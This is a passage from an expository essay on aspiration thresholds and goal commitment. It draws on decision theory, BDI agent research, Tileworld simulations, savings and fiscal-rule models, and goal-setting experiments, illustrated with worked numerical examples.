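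The aspiration can also be a range. In the example with the poor and rich states, an aspiration of 9–11 becomes 1–3 in the poor state and 17–19 in the rich one. An aspiration of "at least 10", which means 10–20 here, becomes 22–32 in the rich state and has to shrink to 2–4 to fit the poor one. The agent in the rich state no longer accepts the maximum of 36, although it originally accepted any total of at least 10.

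The algorithm guarantees that the expected total falls within the initial aspiration range, as long as that aspiration is feasible and the model is correct. This protection differs from the condition on *g* because the agent's later targets depend on its own past actions. But if the model includes a trader, his offers and his fees, no series of trades can push the expected total below the bottom of that range. The guarantee doesn't cover a trader the model omits.

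### Bad models and growing ambitions

The worker and the algorithm both need to know what is feasible. Suppose the rich state offers at most 12, but the agent's model puts the maximum at 36. The agent then aims for 18 and gets at most 12. With 2 from the poor state, it averages at most 7, the same as with the frozen aspiration. An agent without a model can estimate the ranges from experience, and *Non-maximizing policies* reports that early experiments with this were encouraging for a single quantity. Shinriki and colleagues likewise let their learners lower an unattainable level as results came in. But an agent that learns from results relies on evidence that someone else may be able to influence.

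The rule also covers only the evidence that its author foresaw. The seller may have one figure for a railway station and another for the closure of the town's main employer, but none for a flood on her street. She could add a general instruction, such as "ask for what similar houses are selling for", but this works only if similar houses are still selling.

Another problem with a threshold that rises with what the agent can achieve is that the agent aims for more as it becomes more capable. Suppose the agent in the example discovers how to get 360 in the rich state instead of 36, so that the action's range becomes 0 to 182. If its initial aspiration stays at 10, the algorithm sets the aspiration at about 0.2 in the poor state and 19.8 in the rich one, and the average is still 10. But if the user had told the agent to aim for half of what is attainable, its initial aspiration would rise from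 10 to 91.

The worker in a rich market may want exactly that. It is less attractive if the threshold was meant to limit what the agent tries to do. *Non-maximizing policies* proposes aspirations for artificial agents partly because a machine that maximises a badly specified objective may take extreme actions. A machine that always aims for 90% of the attainable maximum would bring back much of this danger as its abilities grew.

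Such a rule can also give an agent a reason to stay weak. Suppose a salesman counts a year as a success if he sells at least half of what he could have sold. He can sell up to 100 machines a year and expects to sell 60. If he learned Spanish, he could sell up to 200, but he expects he would sell only 90. Learning Spanish would therefore turn a success into a failure by his standard, even though he would sell 30 more machines. This happens because his threshold depends on his own ability, which he can change. He could instead base the threshold on the size of the market, or cap it at the point where further sales would be of no use to him, but to set the cap he has to know what he wants the sales for.

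## Exit conditions and when to reconsider

A contingent threshold needs a figure for every circumstance the agent can foresee. If she can't supply them all, she can keep a single figure and name exit conditions, the circumstances in which she will give it up. The house seller, for example, might hold out for $15,000 unless the town's main employer closes. She doesn't have to decide now what she would accept after the closure. She may hold out for a price nobody will ever pay if she names too few exit conditions, but naming too many would leave her hardly committed to anything.

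### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three kinds of commitment for artificial agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Blindly committed agents keep an intention until they believe they have achieved it. Single-minded agents also drop it if they stop believing it is possible. Open-minded agents drop it if they believe they have achieved it or if it is no longer one of their goals. Since agents in this model can only have goals they believe they can achieve, open-minded agents also give up goals they come to believe are impossible.

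Slightly simplified, the rule for a single-minded agent who intends *φ* is

$$\text{INTEND}(\varphi)\ \text{ until }\ \text{BEL}(\varphi)\ \text{ or }\ \neg\,\text{BEL}(\varphi \text{ is possible})$$

where BEL means that she believes something, and ¬ means "not". In this logic, she believes something only if it is true in every world she considers possible. So she doesn't have to be convinced that *φ* is impossible before she drops it. A single world in which *φ* can't be achieved is enough. Taken literally, a worker who thinks there is a 25% chance that no employer will offer her 0.80 couldn't even adopt 0.80 as a goal. An agent who thinks in probabilities needs a different rule, which says how likely failure must be before she gives up.

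Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when she believes she has achieved it, so she must eventually believe this, even if it is false. The worker who searches a hopeless market forever violates the assumption. If she satisfied it and stayed blindly committed, she would stop searching only when she falsely believed she had succeeded.

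Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described two kinds of commitment in 1990. As Rao and Georgeff summarise them, a "fanatically" committed agent keeps her goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that she can't. Despite the name, she is more flexible than a blind agent. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop her goal when she believes that specified conditions hold. Rao and Georgeff match the fanatic with their single-minded agent and the relativized agent with their open-minded one, provided that the agents' beliefs are true.

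A relativized commitment can stop a trader's money pump that exploits an open-minded one. The agent in the original pump wanted 95 while she held a sure sum and 45 while she held a gamble. She was open-minded because she dropped each threshold as soon as she no longer wanted it, and the trader exploited this. If she had instead committed to 95 unless her landlord told her that she owed only 45, buying the gamble would not have released her from that commitment, and the pump would have stopped.

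An agent can also commit to her ends and her means in different ways. Rao and Georgeff mention an agent who can change her ends but won't reconsider her means once she has chosen them. An agent with a frozen threshold instead keeps her end fixed and can change how she pursues it.

### What an exit is worth in the job market

Suppose the worker who pays 0.02 for each job offer commits herself to a threshold of 0.80. The highest offer in her market is 2 with a probability of 1/4, 1 with a probability of 1/2, and 0.5 with a probability of 1/4. As she starts searching, she finds out which market she is in. Her average return depends on when she is willing to drop the 0.80 and what she does next:

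| Commitment to 0.80 | Highest offer 2 | Highest offer 1 | Highest offer 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drops it | 1.37 | 0.80 | falls without limit | falls without limit |
| Drops it if it is unreachable, and stops searching | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Drops it if it is unreachable, and searches with the best threshold | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Uses the best threshold in every market | 1.72 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

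Being able to drop an unreachable goal saves her from an unlimited loss. Falling back on a sensible threshold adds another 0.09. The last 0.09 comes from dropping the 0.80 threshold when it proves too easy, which a single-minded worker has no reason to do because an easy goal is achievable.

This exit also doesn't help her when the goal is barely achievable. If the highest offer were 0.81, a single-minded worker would keep searching even though the search would cost about twice what the job is worth. She could avoid this with an exit based on cost.

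If nobody tells her which market she is in, she has to judge from the offers themselves. No run of low offers can prove that 0.80 is out of reach, so if she waits for proof, she may still search forever. Suppose she decides to quit with nothing if her first *n* offers are all below 0.5, and otherwise to keep searching for 0.80. Her average return is

$$V(n) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1.37)(1 - 4^{-n}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80)(1 - 2^{-n}) - \tfrac{1}{4}(0.02)\,n$$

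The first two terms are her returns from the two better markets, reduced by the chance that she leaves them by mistake. The third is what she spends in the poorest market before she quits. *V*(*n*) is highest when *n* is 6. After six such offers, she is 97% sure that she is in the poorest market. This rule earns her 0.71 on average, only about 0.04 less than if she had known her market from the start.

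She would earn less with a cruder exit rule that counted refusals and ignored how low the offers were. Under that rule, she would do best to quit after 13 refusals, and she would earn 0.65. The rule misses that an offer of 0.7, though below her threshold, proves that she isn't in the poorest market.

### When thinking again takes time

The worker pays for offers but loses nothing by thinking about them. An agent that has to act quickly, however, loses time it could have spent pursuing a goal when it stops to reconsider that goal.

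Computer scientists have studied this problem in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in their 1991 paper *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They compared "bold" agents, which finished each plan before making another, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step, and with agents in between. They also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

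Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Caution hurt performance more when planning took longer. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani objects that "bold" could equally mean ready to change plans, and calls the bold agents "stubborn" instead.

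A stubborn agent will keep walking towards a hole that has already disappeared, so Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered only after particular events. Agents did better if they made a new plan when their target disappeared, and better still if they also did so when a nearer hole appeared. But agents that reacted to every new hole did worse than blindly committed ones, except in fast-changing worlds, because they spent time considering new holes that mostly weren't worth a change of plan.

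In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running each combination 51 times. The agents ranged from the most committed, which seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, to the least committed, which stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

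The most committed agent did better on average at every speed, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage first grew as the world sped up, because there were more distractions to ignore and less time to think about them. It then shrank, because ignoring new options meant missing more good opportunities. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not help further.

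Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found that the least committed agent did best. Pollack's richer world may have made each round of thinking more demanding. Pollack's committed agents could also make exceptions for options that looked important enough, so they were less rigid than agents that always finished their plans.

People seem to watch their own goals more closely than the alternatives. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, describe an experiment in which participants worked towards a goal they had chosen while its value and the value of other goals kept changing. They reacted more when their own goal lost value than when another gained value, and they paid less and less attention to the alternatives as they went on. This resembles an agent that makes a new plan when its target disappears but ignores new targets. Ignoring alternatives saves effort,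 but the participants sometimes stayed with a goal when they should have switched.

### A cheap test for reopening a plan

An agent could also decide as it goes along whether reconsidering is worthwhile. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that compares the value of the next step in its current plan with the estimated benefit of making a new plan, after a deduction for the time planning would take. It reconsiders only if the second figure is higher. In the Tileworld simulation, it outperformed agents whose degree of commitment was fixed in advance. But it needed to know how its environment tended to change, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know this.

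Estimating the benefit of thinking also takes thought. Cariani argues that a test for reopening a plan must take much less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Such a test will sometimes be wrong, because one that always correctly predicted which options the agent would choose would make deliberation unnecessary.

Cariani proposes looking at single features that the agent can check at almost no cost. The agent reopens its plan if, on at least one such feature *i*, a rival option beats the current one by more than a set margin:

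$$d_i(\text{rival}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is an option's score on the feature and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the margin for that feature. A Tileworld agent might compare only the points a hole is worth and its distance. The house seller might reopen the question of her price if a house on her street sells for at least $5,000 more than her threshold. She needs only one number for this, and she doesn't have to value her own house again each time the local paper arrives.

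Reopening the question doesn't commit her to a new answer. She may look into the sale, find that the other house had a much larger garden, and go back to $15,000. This gives her some protection against a buyer who makes a spectacular offer to get her attention and mentions only later that he won't pay for ten years. If she reads the terms carefully, he wastes an hour of her time but doesn't change her threshold.

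The test misses options that are slightly better in several ways. Suppose a Tileworld agent reopens its plan only for a hole worth at least 3 more points or at least 3 steps nearer. It will ignore a hole worth 2 more points and 2 steps nearer, even if that hole is the best one on the grid. Smaller margins would catch it but interrupt the agent more often. Cariani hasn't tested the proposal in simulations, so we don't know how well it would do against the Tileworld agents.

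### Doubting that a goal is achievable or desirable

People who hold a goal for decades will probably doubt it at some point. Baard (2015), in *Change of Plans?*, distinguishes doubts about whether a goal is achievable from doubts about whether it is desirable. Either kind of doubt may be a reason to reconsider the goal, but it isn't always one.

Suppose the seller wants $15,000 because she owes the bank that amount. If she learns that nobody has paid more than $11,000 for a similar house since the employer closed, she has reason to doubt that she can get $15,000. If the bank cancels her debt, she can get $15,000 as easily as before, but she no longer has that reason to insist on it. A single-minded seller would respond to the sale prices but ignore the cancellation of her debt.

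Baard (2016) suggests considering how valid a doubt is and which level of a hierarchy of goals and means it concerns. The seller's hierarchy has the debt at the top, the $15,000 below it, and her advertisement at the bottom. If nobody has seen the advertisement, she should change the advertisement and leave the price alone. A buyer who tells her that $15,000 is absurd casts doubt on the price, but he would benefit from a lower one, so his opinion is weak evidence.

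Even a well-founded doubt about achievability may not be a reason to drop a goal. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, start from the idea that people set goals in order to achieve them. They argue that a goal should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. It doesn't have to be fully attainable. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, expresses the underlying idea in terms of probability. A goal *G* does its job if

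$$P(\text{reaching or approaching } G \mid \text{adopting } G) > P(\text{reaching or approaching } G)$$

By this standard, a government may be right to keep a goal it will never reach, even though a single-minded agent would drop the goal once it believed it was impossible. Sweden's "Vision Zero" has the long-run goal that nobody is killed or seriously injured in traffic. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) cautiously defends such goals against the objection that they are useless for choosing means. Suppose a town has 20 road deaths a year. If aiming for zero would reduce them to 12 and aiming for 15 would reduce them to 15, the unattainable goal would save three more lives a year.

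This reasoning depends on partial success being worth something. With a step utility, 12 deaths would be as much of a failure as 20, and an unreachable threshold would give the town no reason to do anything. The same issue arises with the target of limiting global warming to 2°C. In a 2016 thesis, Baard asks whether that target is still sensible if the world becomes ever less likely to meet it. If the target stands in for the harm that warming does, missing it by a little is much better than missing it by a lot, and giving up all effort once 2°C is out of reach would be a mistake.

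Olsson notes that the inequality can't be the only test of a goal, because trivial goals pass it easily. For example, someone who decides to raise her hand will almost certainly succeed. The inequality is more useful for choosing between goals that are otherwise equally attractive.

According to Olsson, how approachable a goal is depends on how close one can get to it, how certainly, and at what cost. In the market where offers went up to 0.81, the worker's goal failed only the cost criterion.

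To know when to use an exit, an agent also has to be able to measure her progress. Olsson considers this crucial for deciding whether to continue a course of action, change it or give it up. One of Edvardsson and Hansson's examples, which Olsson repeats, is a team that sets detailed targets for a season of 20 games, including 12 wins by at least two goals. After nine games without such a win, only 11 remain, so the team knows it can't meet the target. Another team aims to beat everyone hands down. That goal can't be met after the first narrow win, but it may still inspire the players, so Olsson thinks it could be the better goal.

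A person can also adopt a goal with later revision in mind. *Cautious utopias* recommends this for environmental goals that people believe, but are not certain, are achievable and will remain desirable. People can adjust such goals if the facts or their desires change.

### Taking up a goal again

An agent may drop a goal as impossible and later discover that it is achievable. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, describe an artificial agent that can take up such a goal again. It keeps a list, ordered by priority, of requests from other agents to pursue goals. A request leaves the list only if the agent that made it cancels it. The artificial agent doesn't pursue a goal while it believes the goal is impossible, but the request stays on the list.

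The agent considers requests in order of importance and accepts each one that is compatible with its beliefs and with the requests it has already accepted. Suppose a worker's family asks her to find a job that pays at least 0.80 and, if possible, to stay in her home town. She could do either on its own, but she believes that no job in the town pays more than 0.5, so she pursues the salary and sets aside the wish to stay. If she learns that a new firm in the town pays up to 1, she can pursue both without anyone repeating the request.

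Shapiro and Brewka sketch a similar treatment of goals that the agent wrongly believes it has achieved. If the house seller stops looking for a buyer because she has a cheque for $15,000, and the cheque bounces, she should start looking again.

Being able to return to a goal can be valuable. Suppose the worker reads a report that she is in the poorest market and lowers her threshold from 0.80 to 0.36, but the report is wrong and the highest offer is 1. If she keeps the lower threshold, she earns about 0.65 on average. If she learns of the mistake before she accepts a job and goes back to 0.80, she earns 0.80 from then on.

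### Thresholds that can only fall

An agent who has lowered her threshold may have a reason not to let herself raise it again. If the threshold can only fall, a trader can't lead her through a cycle of trades by moving it down and back up.

An agent has a sure 50 and a threshold of 95. A trader charges her 1 to swap the 50 for an even chance of 100 or 0. He then shows her a forged notice that the gamble's top prize has been cut from 100 to 60. She now believes that 95 is out of reach, lowers her threshold to 45, and pays another 1 to swap back, which leaves her with a sure 48. After that, no change in her threshold can make her pay for another swap, because 48 meets any threshold of 45 or lower.

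More generally, a trader can't lead her in a circle while her threshold and her beliefs about the odds stay the same. If her beliefs don't change, every circle must therefore include at least one drop in her threshold. Suppose the threshold starts at *t*<sub>0</sub>, never falls below *t*<sub>min</sub>, and falls by at least *δ* each time. Then

$$\text{number of circles} \le \frac{t_0 - t_{\min}}{\delta}$$

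If her threshold can fall from 95 to 45 in steps of at least 10, she can go around at most five times, and if she loses 2 each time, she loses at most 10 in total. This limit covers only losses caused by changes in her threshold. A trader who can make her believe anything he likes about the odds could exploit her even if her threshold were frozen.

A trader may not need a circle to profit from a falling threshold. A buyer who falsely convinces the house seller that the main employer is closing may get her to accept $11,000 instead of $15,000. He gains $4,000 from one rumour, while a trader who earned $2 per circle would need 2,000 circles to make as much. Even if she finds out before the sale that the rumour was false, her threshold stays at $11,000 because it can only fall.

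Lowering her threshold also puts more of what she already has at risk. If she accepts any trade that keeps her above the threshold, a trader who persuades her to lower it from 45 to 20 can take another 25 from her.

Allowing her to return to her old threshold would undo this kind of damage, but it would also let the trader repeat the pump. After the agent with the sure 50 has paid to swap back, the trader can admit that the notice was false. If she then returns to 95, she will buy the gamble again, and he can forge another notice. If she limits herself to one return to 95, he can pump her at most twice, at a total cost of 4, but she then cannot correct her second mistake.

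As with a contingent threshold, she does better if both the exit and the return depend on outside evidence that the trader can't influence, such as the public register in the house seller's case. Shapiro and Brewka's agent is safe under the same condition. Its goals depend only on its list of requests and its beliefs, so if the list stays the same, a trader can make its goals cycle only by making its beliefs cycle.

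## Partial commitment through floors, escape clauses and revisable goals

The house seller can check the public register to see whether her exit condition holds, and a trader can't alter the entries. Many people have no such source. A woman who decides to leave her savings alone except in an emergency will have to judge for herself whether a broken boiler counts as one. She will know much more about the boiler when it breaks than she does now, but the money will also tempt her, so she has to decide in advance how much choice to leave herself.

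### A saver who doesn't trust herself

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, gave this problem an exact form. A saver has an amount *y* to divide between spending now, *c*, and savings for later, *k*. Before she divides it, she learns how badly she needs money now. This need, *θ*, is her "taste shock", and nobody else can observe it. (If others could, she could write a contingent rule with an amount for each need.)

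When she plans ahead, she wants to maximise the average of

$$\theta\,U(c) + W(k)$$

over all the needs she might have, where *U* and *W* are the utilities of spending and saving. On the day, she maximises

$$\theta\,U(c) + \beta\,W(k)$$

where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is below 1, she has a present bias, which means that she gives the present more weight on the day than she thought right in advance. She doesn't change her mind about what counts as a need, only about how much the future matters.

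She chooses a set of permitted combinations of *c* and *k* in advance, then picks her favourite from it on the day. She should permit every combination she can afford if she had no present bias, and only the one that suits her need if she already knew that need.

Suppose she has 100, her need *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, both utilities are logarithmic, and *β* is 2/3. In advance, she wants to spend 100*θ*/(*θ* + 1), but on the day she wants to spend 100*θ*/(*θ* + *β*), which is always more.

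| Need | Spending she would choose in advance | Spending she wants on the day | Spending if she must save at least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 69 | 60 |
| 2 | 67 | 75 | 60 |

Her best rule is to require savings of at least 40 and leave the rest to her later judgment. With a need of *θ*, she spends on the day what she would have chosen in advance for a need of *θ*/*β*, which here is 1.5 times as large. If she wants to spend 60, she might have a need of 1.5 and be judging it calmly, or a need of 1 and be giving in to temptation. But if she wants to spend more than 67, she must be giving in to temptation, because she would have approved that in advance only for a need above 2, and her need is never that high. So she loses nothing by ruling out spending above 67.

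Amador and colleagues show that she should go further. In this example, the floor should start to bind at the need *θ<sub>p</sub>* for which

$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p]$$

The left side is the need she acts on at that point, and the right side is her average true need in all the cases where the floor binds. Here *θ<sub>p</sub>* is 1, and both sides are 1.5. The floor therefore holds her to spending 60, the amount she would have chosen in advance for the average of those cases. The floor is too strict when her need is 2 and too lenient when it is just above 1.

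The next table compares this floor with a fixed amount and with complete freedom. Each figure is the loss from her original 100 that would leave her as badly off as being unable to match spending to need in the way she would have wished in advance.

| Rule | Loss if *β* is 2/3 | Loss if *β* is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely on the day | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| Always spend 50 and save 50 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
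| Save at least 40 (or at least 45 if *β* is 1/3) | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Fixing the amount does more harm than giving in when the temptation is weaker, and less when it is stronger. The floor does less harm than either in both cases, because it lets her respond to small needs and stops her only where her judgment is least reliable.

Some minimum-savings requirement is part of the best rule whenever there is a highest possible need, but it isn't always the whole rule. Let *F*(*θ*) be the probability that her need is at most *θ*, and let *f* be the corresponding density. A floor on its own is best if and only if

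$$G(\theta) = F(\theta) + (1 - \beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

increases all the way up to *θ<sub>p</sub>*. If *f* is smooth, this means that it mustn't fall too steeply. When *β* is 2/3, it may fall by up to about 4% for every 1% increase in need.

The slope matters because she could also forbid a range in the middle, such as spending between 30 and 40. On a day when she would have chosen an amount in that range, she has to spend either 30 or 40 instead. By her earlier standard, she is better off if she spends 30, because she saves more, and worse off if she spends 40. When larger needs are much rarer than smaller ones, she will mostly spend 30, so forbidding the range is worthwhile. The condition holds for many common distributions, and for nearly all of them if the temptation is mild.

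She can put the floor into practice by putting 40 in an account she can't touch until later, provided it pays the same interest as her ordinary one.

### A floor under an aspiration threshold

The saver's floor limits what she may do, whereas an aspiration threshold is what a person counts as enough. But a person can also put a floor under her threshold. If the house seller knows that she gets tired of showing people round, she can decide to raise her $15,000 threshold on good news and lower it on bad news, but never below $13,000. She can then respond to news of a railway station, and a tiring week can't bring her threshold more than $2,000 below where it started.

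The saver's result doesn't automatically apply to the seller. The saver can always meet her floor because she already has the 100, and she is uncertain only about how much she will need it. The seller learns about what price she can get, and if nobody will pay more than $11,000, a floor of $13,000 leaves her with an unsold house. Amador and colleagues also consider a saver with an uncertain income and show that her problem is equivalent to the original one if her utility is exponential, but she must still have enough income to save the minimum.

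The saver also knows which way she will go wrong, but the seller may be tempted either to sell cheaply because she is tired or to refuse good offers because she is proud of the house. A floor on her threshold would make the second problem worse, so she would need a ceiling instead.

The argument for a floor also depends on her need having a maximum. Suppose instead that large needs are rare but have no upper limit, and that the average of her needs above any given level is twice that level. On the day, she acts as if her need were 1.5 times its true size. A spending limit that started to bind at some level of need would hold her to the amount that suits 1.5 times that level, but her average need in the cases it affected would be twice that level. Any limit would therefore be too strict on average. Amador and colleagues show that complete freedom is best for distributions of this kind. If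 the average were only 4/3 of the level, she should permit herself just one spending amount.

Finally, the saver never treats 39 as worthless. She values each unit she saves or spends, and she chose the floor because it serves the underlying value of both saving and spending. If the seller adopts a floor for the same reason, she shouldn't gamble with the house to reach it, as an agent with a step utility might.

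### When one need predicts the next

If the saver faces the same temptation every day, but each day's need is unrelated to the last, she can treat each day as a new problem and will never want to change tomorrow's rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) found that this changes when needs persist. It studied a government that has a present bias towards public spending and privately learns each year how valuable that spending would be.

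The best rule to set in advance then becomes too lenient next year if the government spends a lot this year. A student could use a similar rule for her reading, under which she must also take tomorrow off if she excuses herself as ill today. If she really is ill, she will probably need tomorrow off anyway. If she is only feeling lazy, she will lose a day she would like to spend reading, which gives her a reason not to pretend.

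The same thing happens in Halac and Yared's three-year example, where spending has a weight of 2 in an ordinary year and 3 in a crisis, and the government discounts each year by 10%. Suppose each year has a 75% chance of being followed by one of the same kind. After a crisis, the best rule for the second year, taken on its own, makes the government save about 46% of its remaining resources. If the rule requires exactly 44% instead, a government that had a real crisis loses very little. A government that invented the crisis loses nearly three times as much, because its second year will probably be ordinary and it would then want to save more than 44%.

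But when the second year comes, even a government that isn't tempted would prefer the 46% rule. Diachronic consistency would require it to carry out a part of the plan that serves only as a deterrent. If the government can renegotiate next year's rule in advance, the deterrent fails, and the government is left with a simpler debt limit that depends only on its current debt and last year's need. That limit is worse when judged from the start, though it has an advantage for a government with many bad years. In some cases, the periods of leniency in the more elaborate rule eventually drive the government to the maximum possible debt.

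### Breaking the rule at a price

Governments can usually break their fiscal rules, whereas the saver's locked account made it impossible to break hers. Halac and Yared (2022) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and that governments comply with the limits only about half the time.

In their model, society can punish a government that exceeds its deficit limit, but the punishment also hurts society and can't be larger than a certain size. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for any breach, however small. The government always complies if that penalty is severe enough. Otherwise, society must choose between a loose limit that the government will always respect and a tight one that it will sometimes break.

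The tight limit is better only if extreme needs are rare. Suppose the penalty for each breach causes a social loss of 5. If the government has an extreme need once in 20 years, the average loss is 0.25 a year, which better discipline in the other 19 years may outweigh. If it has such a need every other year, the average loss is 2.5 a year, and a looser limit is probably better. So a government that breaks its rule in a crisis may be doing what the rule's designers intended. Halac and Yared add that if nobody outside the government can impose the penalty, it takes the form of a period of overspending.

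Retirement accounts that charge a fee for early withdrawal are a form of partial commitment. Amador and colleagues had concluded that with only two possible levels of need, the best rule never wastes money on such a fee. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that this was wrong, and that even with a continuous range of needs the best rule can impose a cost on savers with the greatest need. *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012) explains that the original analysis had assumed the saver withdraws something in every period, whatever her need. It also finds that, where the ideal is out of reach, the best contract is more likely to include a fee if emergencies are rare and severe.

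The saver could also require proof instead of a fee. She might let herself spend up to 60 without explanation, and more if she shows a trustee the hospital bill. With a need of 2, she could then spend 67, as she would have wished in advance. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* that a limit with such an escape clause is best if checking is cheap enough. If checking costs more, it may be better to require it only for a middle range of requests. International trade agreements work similarly. Beshkar and Bond (2017) describe in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* how governments in the World Trade Organization can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must show that circumstances justify a higher one.

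A trustee also makes an exit condition harder to abuse. The house seller might let herself go below $13,000 only if a surveyor confirms that local prices have collapsed. A fee doesn't require anyone to check the facts, but she has to know herself well enough to set it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John gives the example of someone who tells her friends that she will run a marathon, so that the fear of embarrassment will keep her training. If she has overestimated her willpower, she gives up anyway and suffers the embarrassment without getting fit.

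### Goals as self-imposed pressure

Most people who set themselves a goal have no locked account or trustee to hold them to it. Economists have explained how such a goal could still work by treating it as a reference point that a person chooses for herself. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024) use such a model in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, building on earlier work by Koch and Nafziger. In the model, a person who falls short of her goal feels a loss, and the prospect of that loss can offset her present bias.

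Suppose a student will gain 11 from each chapter she reads before an exam. On the same scale, the first chapter takes 2 in effort, the second 4, the third 6, and so on. When she plans a few days ahead, she wants to read five chapters, because the fifth takes 10 and the sixth would take 12. On the day, with a *β* of 0.6, each chapter seems worth only 6.6, so she stops after three. If she has set a goal of five and each missing chapter would hurt by 4, each of the five seems worth 10.6, and she reads them all.

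She could also lower the goal on the day. In the model this hurts too, though perhaps less than missing the goal. If lowering it hurts by 3 per chapter, keeping the fifth chapter is worth only 9.6 to her, less than the 10 she would give up to read it, so she lowers her goal to four and reads four. That is still one chapter more than she would have read without a goal. If lowering the goal hurt by only 1 per chapter, she would cut it to three and read no more than she would have without it.

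A goal can also push too hard. In Hsiaw (2014), in *Goal-Setting and Self-Control*, someone can end a project at any time and collect its current value, minus a fixed cost *I*. The value rises and falls at random, so waiting may pay off. A person with a present bias undervalues this chance and stops too early. If she also compares what she gets with a goal, she has an extra reason to wait. When the goal is realistic, she stops once the value reaches

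$$x = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1 - \eta}\, I$$

where *γ* is higher for more impatient people and *η* is the weight she gives to the comparison. This *x* is an aspiration threshold, and a larger *η* raises it.

Suppose an owner can sell her business whenever she likes, and closing the sale costs 100. Let *γ* be 2 for an owner without a present bias and 3 for one who has it:

| Owner | Weight on the goal | Price at which she sells | Value of her position, as a share of the best possible |
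|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| No present bias | 0.5 | 400 | 75% |
| Present bias | 0 | 150 | 89% |
| Present bias | 0.5 | 200 | 100% |
| Present bias | 1 | 300 | 89% |

The goal exactly corrects the second owner's impatience when its weight is 0.5, but with a weight of 1 she waits so long that she is no better off than with no goal. The owner without a present bias had nothing to correct, and the goal reduces what her business is worth to her by a quarter. She eventually gets 400, but on average she waits too long for it.

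These figures assume she always judges herself by the realistic goal she set earlier. Hsiaw also considers someone who, when she sells, may switch to a very low goal she is sure to beat. If the owner with a *γ* of 3 uses the realistic goal more than two thirds of the time, caring about goals still makes her wait longer. If she uses it less often, caring about goals makes her sell sooner, because she looks forward to beating the low one. In this version, even someone without a present bias can benefit from having goals, but only because she enjoys the flattering comparison.

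### An experiment with goals set five days early

Kaiser and colleagues tested whether a goal still works when people can revise it. They paid men in Denmark, mostly students, to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones. The men worked online and could stop whenever they liked, and their pay per table fell as they went on. The researchers recruited only men because earlier studies had found smaller effects of goals on women and the budget was limited.

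Some of the men set a goal five days before the work, some set one just before starting, and some did both. The men who did both didn't know in advance that they would get a chance to revise. No one lost any money by missing a goal. A total of 326 men reached the main work stage:

| Group | Men | Average goal five days ahead | Average goal on the day | Average number of tables completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
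| Late goal only | 87 | none | 229 | 190 |
| Early goal only | 77 | 263 | none | 213 |
| Both, with the early goal on screen | 82 | 281 | 234 | 224 |
| Both, with the revised goal on screen | 80 | 275 | 250 | 246 |

The early goals were higher than the late ones, as one would expect if the men were trying to counter a temptation they foresaw. The men who could revise their goals cut them by 36 tables on average. Even so, those who worked with the revised goal on screen completed 57 more tables than those who had set only a late goal. If early goals had no effect, a difference that large would arise only about 1% of the time.

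The men who set only an early goal completed 23 more tables than the late group, which could easily be chance. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 900 men to test a difference of that size properly. Some of these men may also have revised their goals privately. In a later survey, 20 of the 64 who replied said they had lowered theirs. A strict correction for testing several hypotheses at once also weakens the main result, raising the figure of about 1% to about 6%. Kaiser and colleagues call their results tentative and ask for replications.

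How the early goal helped is also unclear. The revised goals averaged 242 and the late ones 229, a difference that could be chance. If the early goal had worked like the student's goal of five chapters, it should have kept the revised goals well above the late ones. The men who revised seem instead to have set new goals almost from scratch and then worked harder to reach them. On average they met their revised goals, while the men with only a late goal fell 39 tables short. Perhaps the first goal stayed in their minds as they worked.

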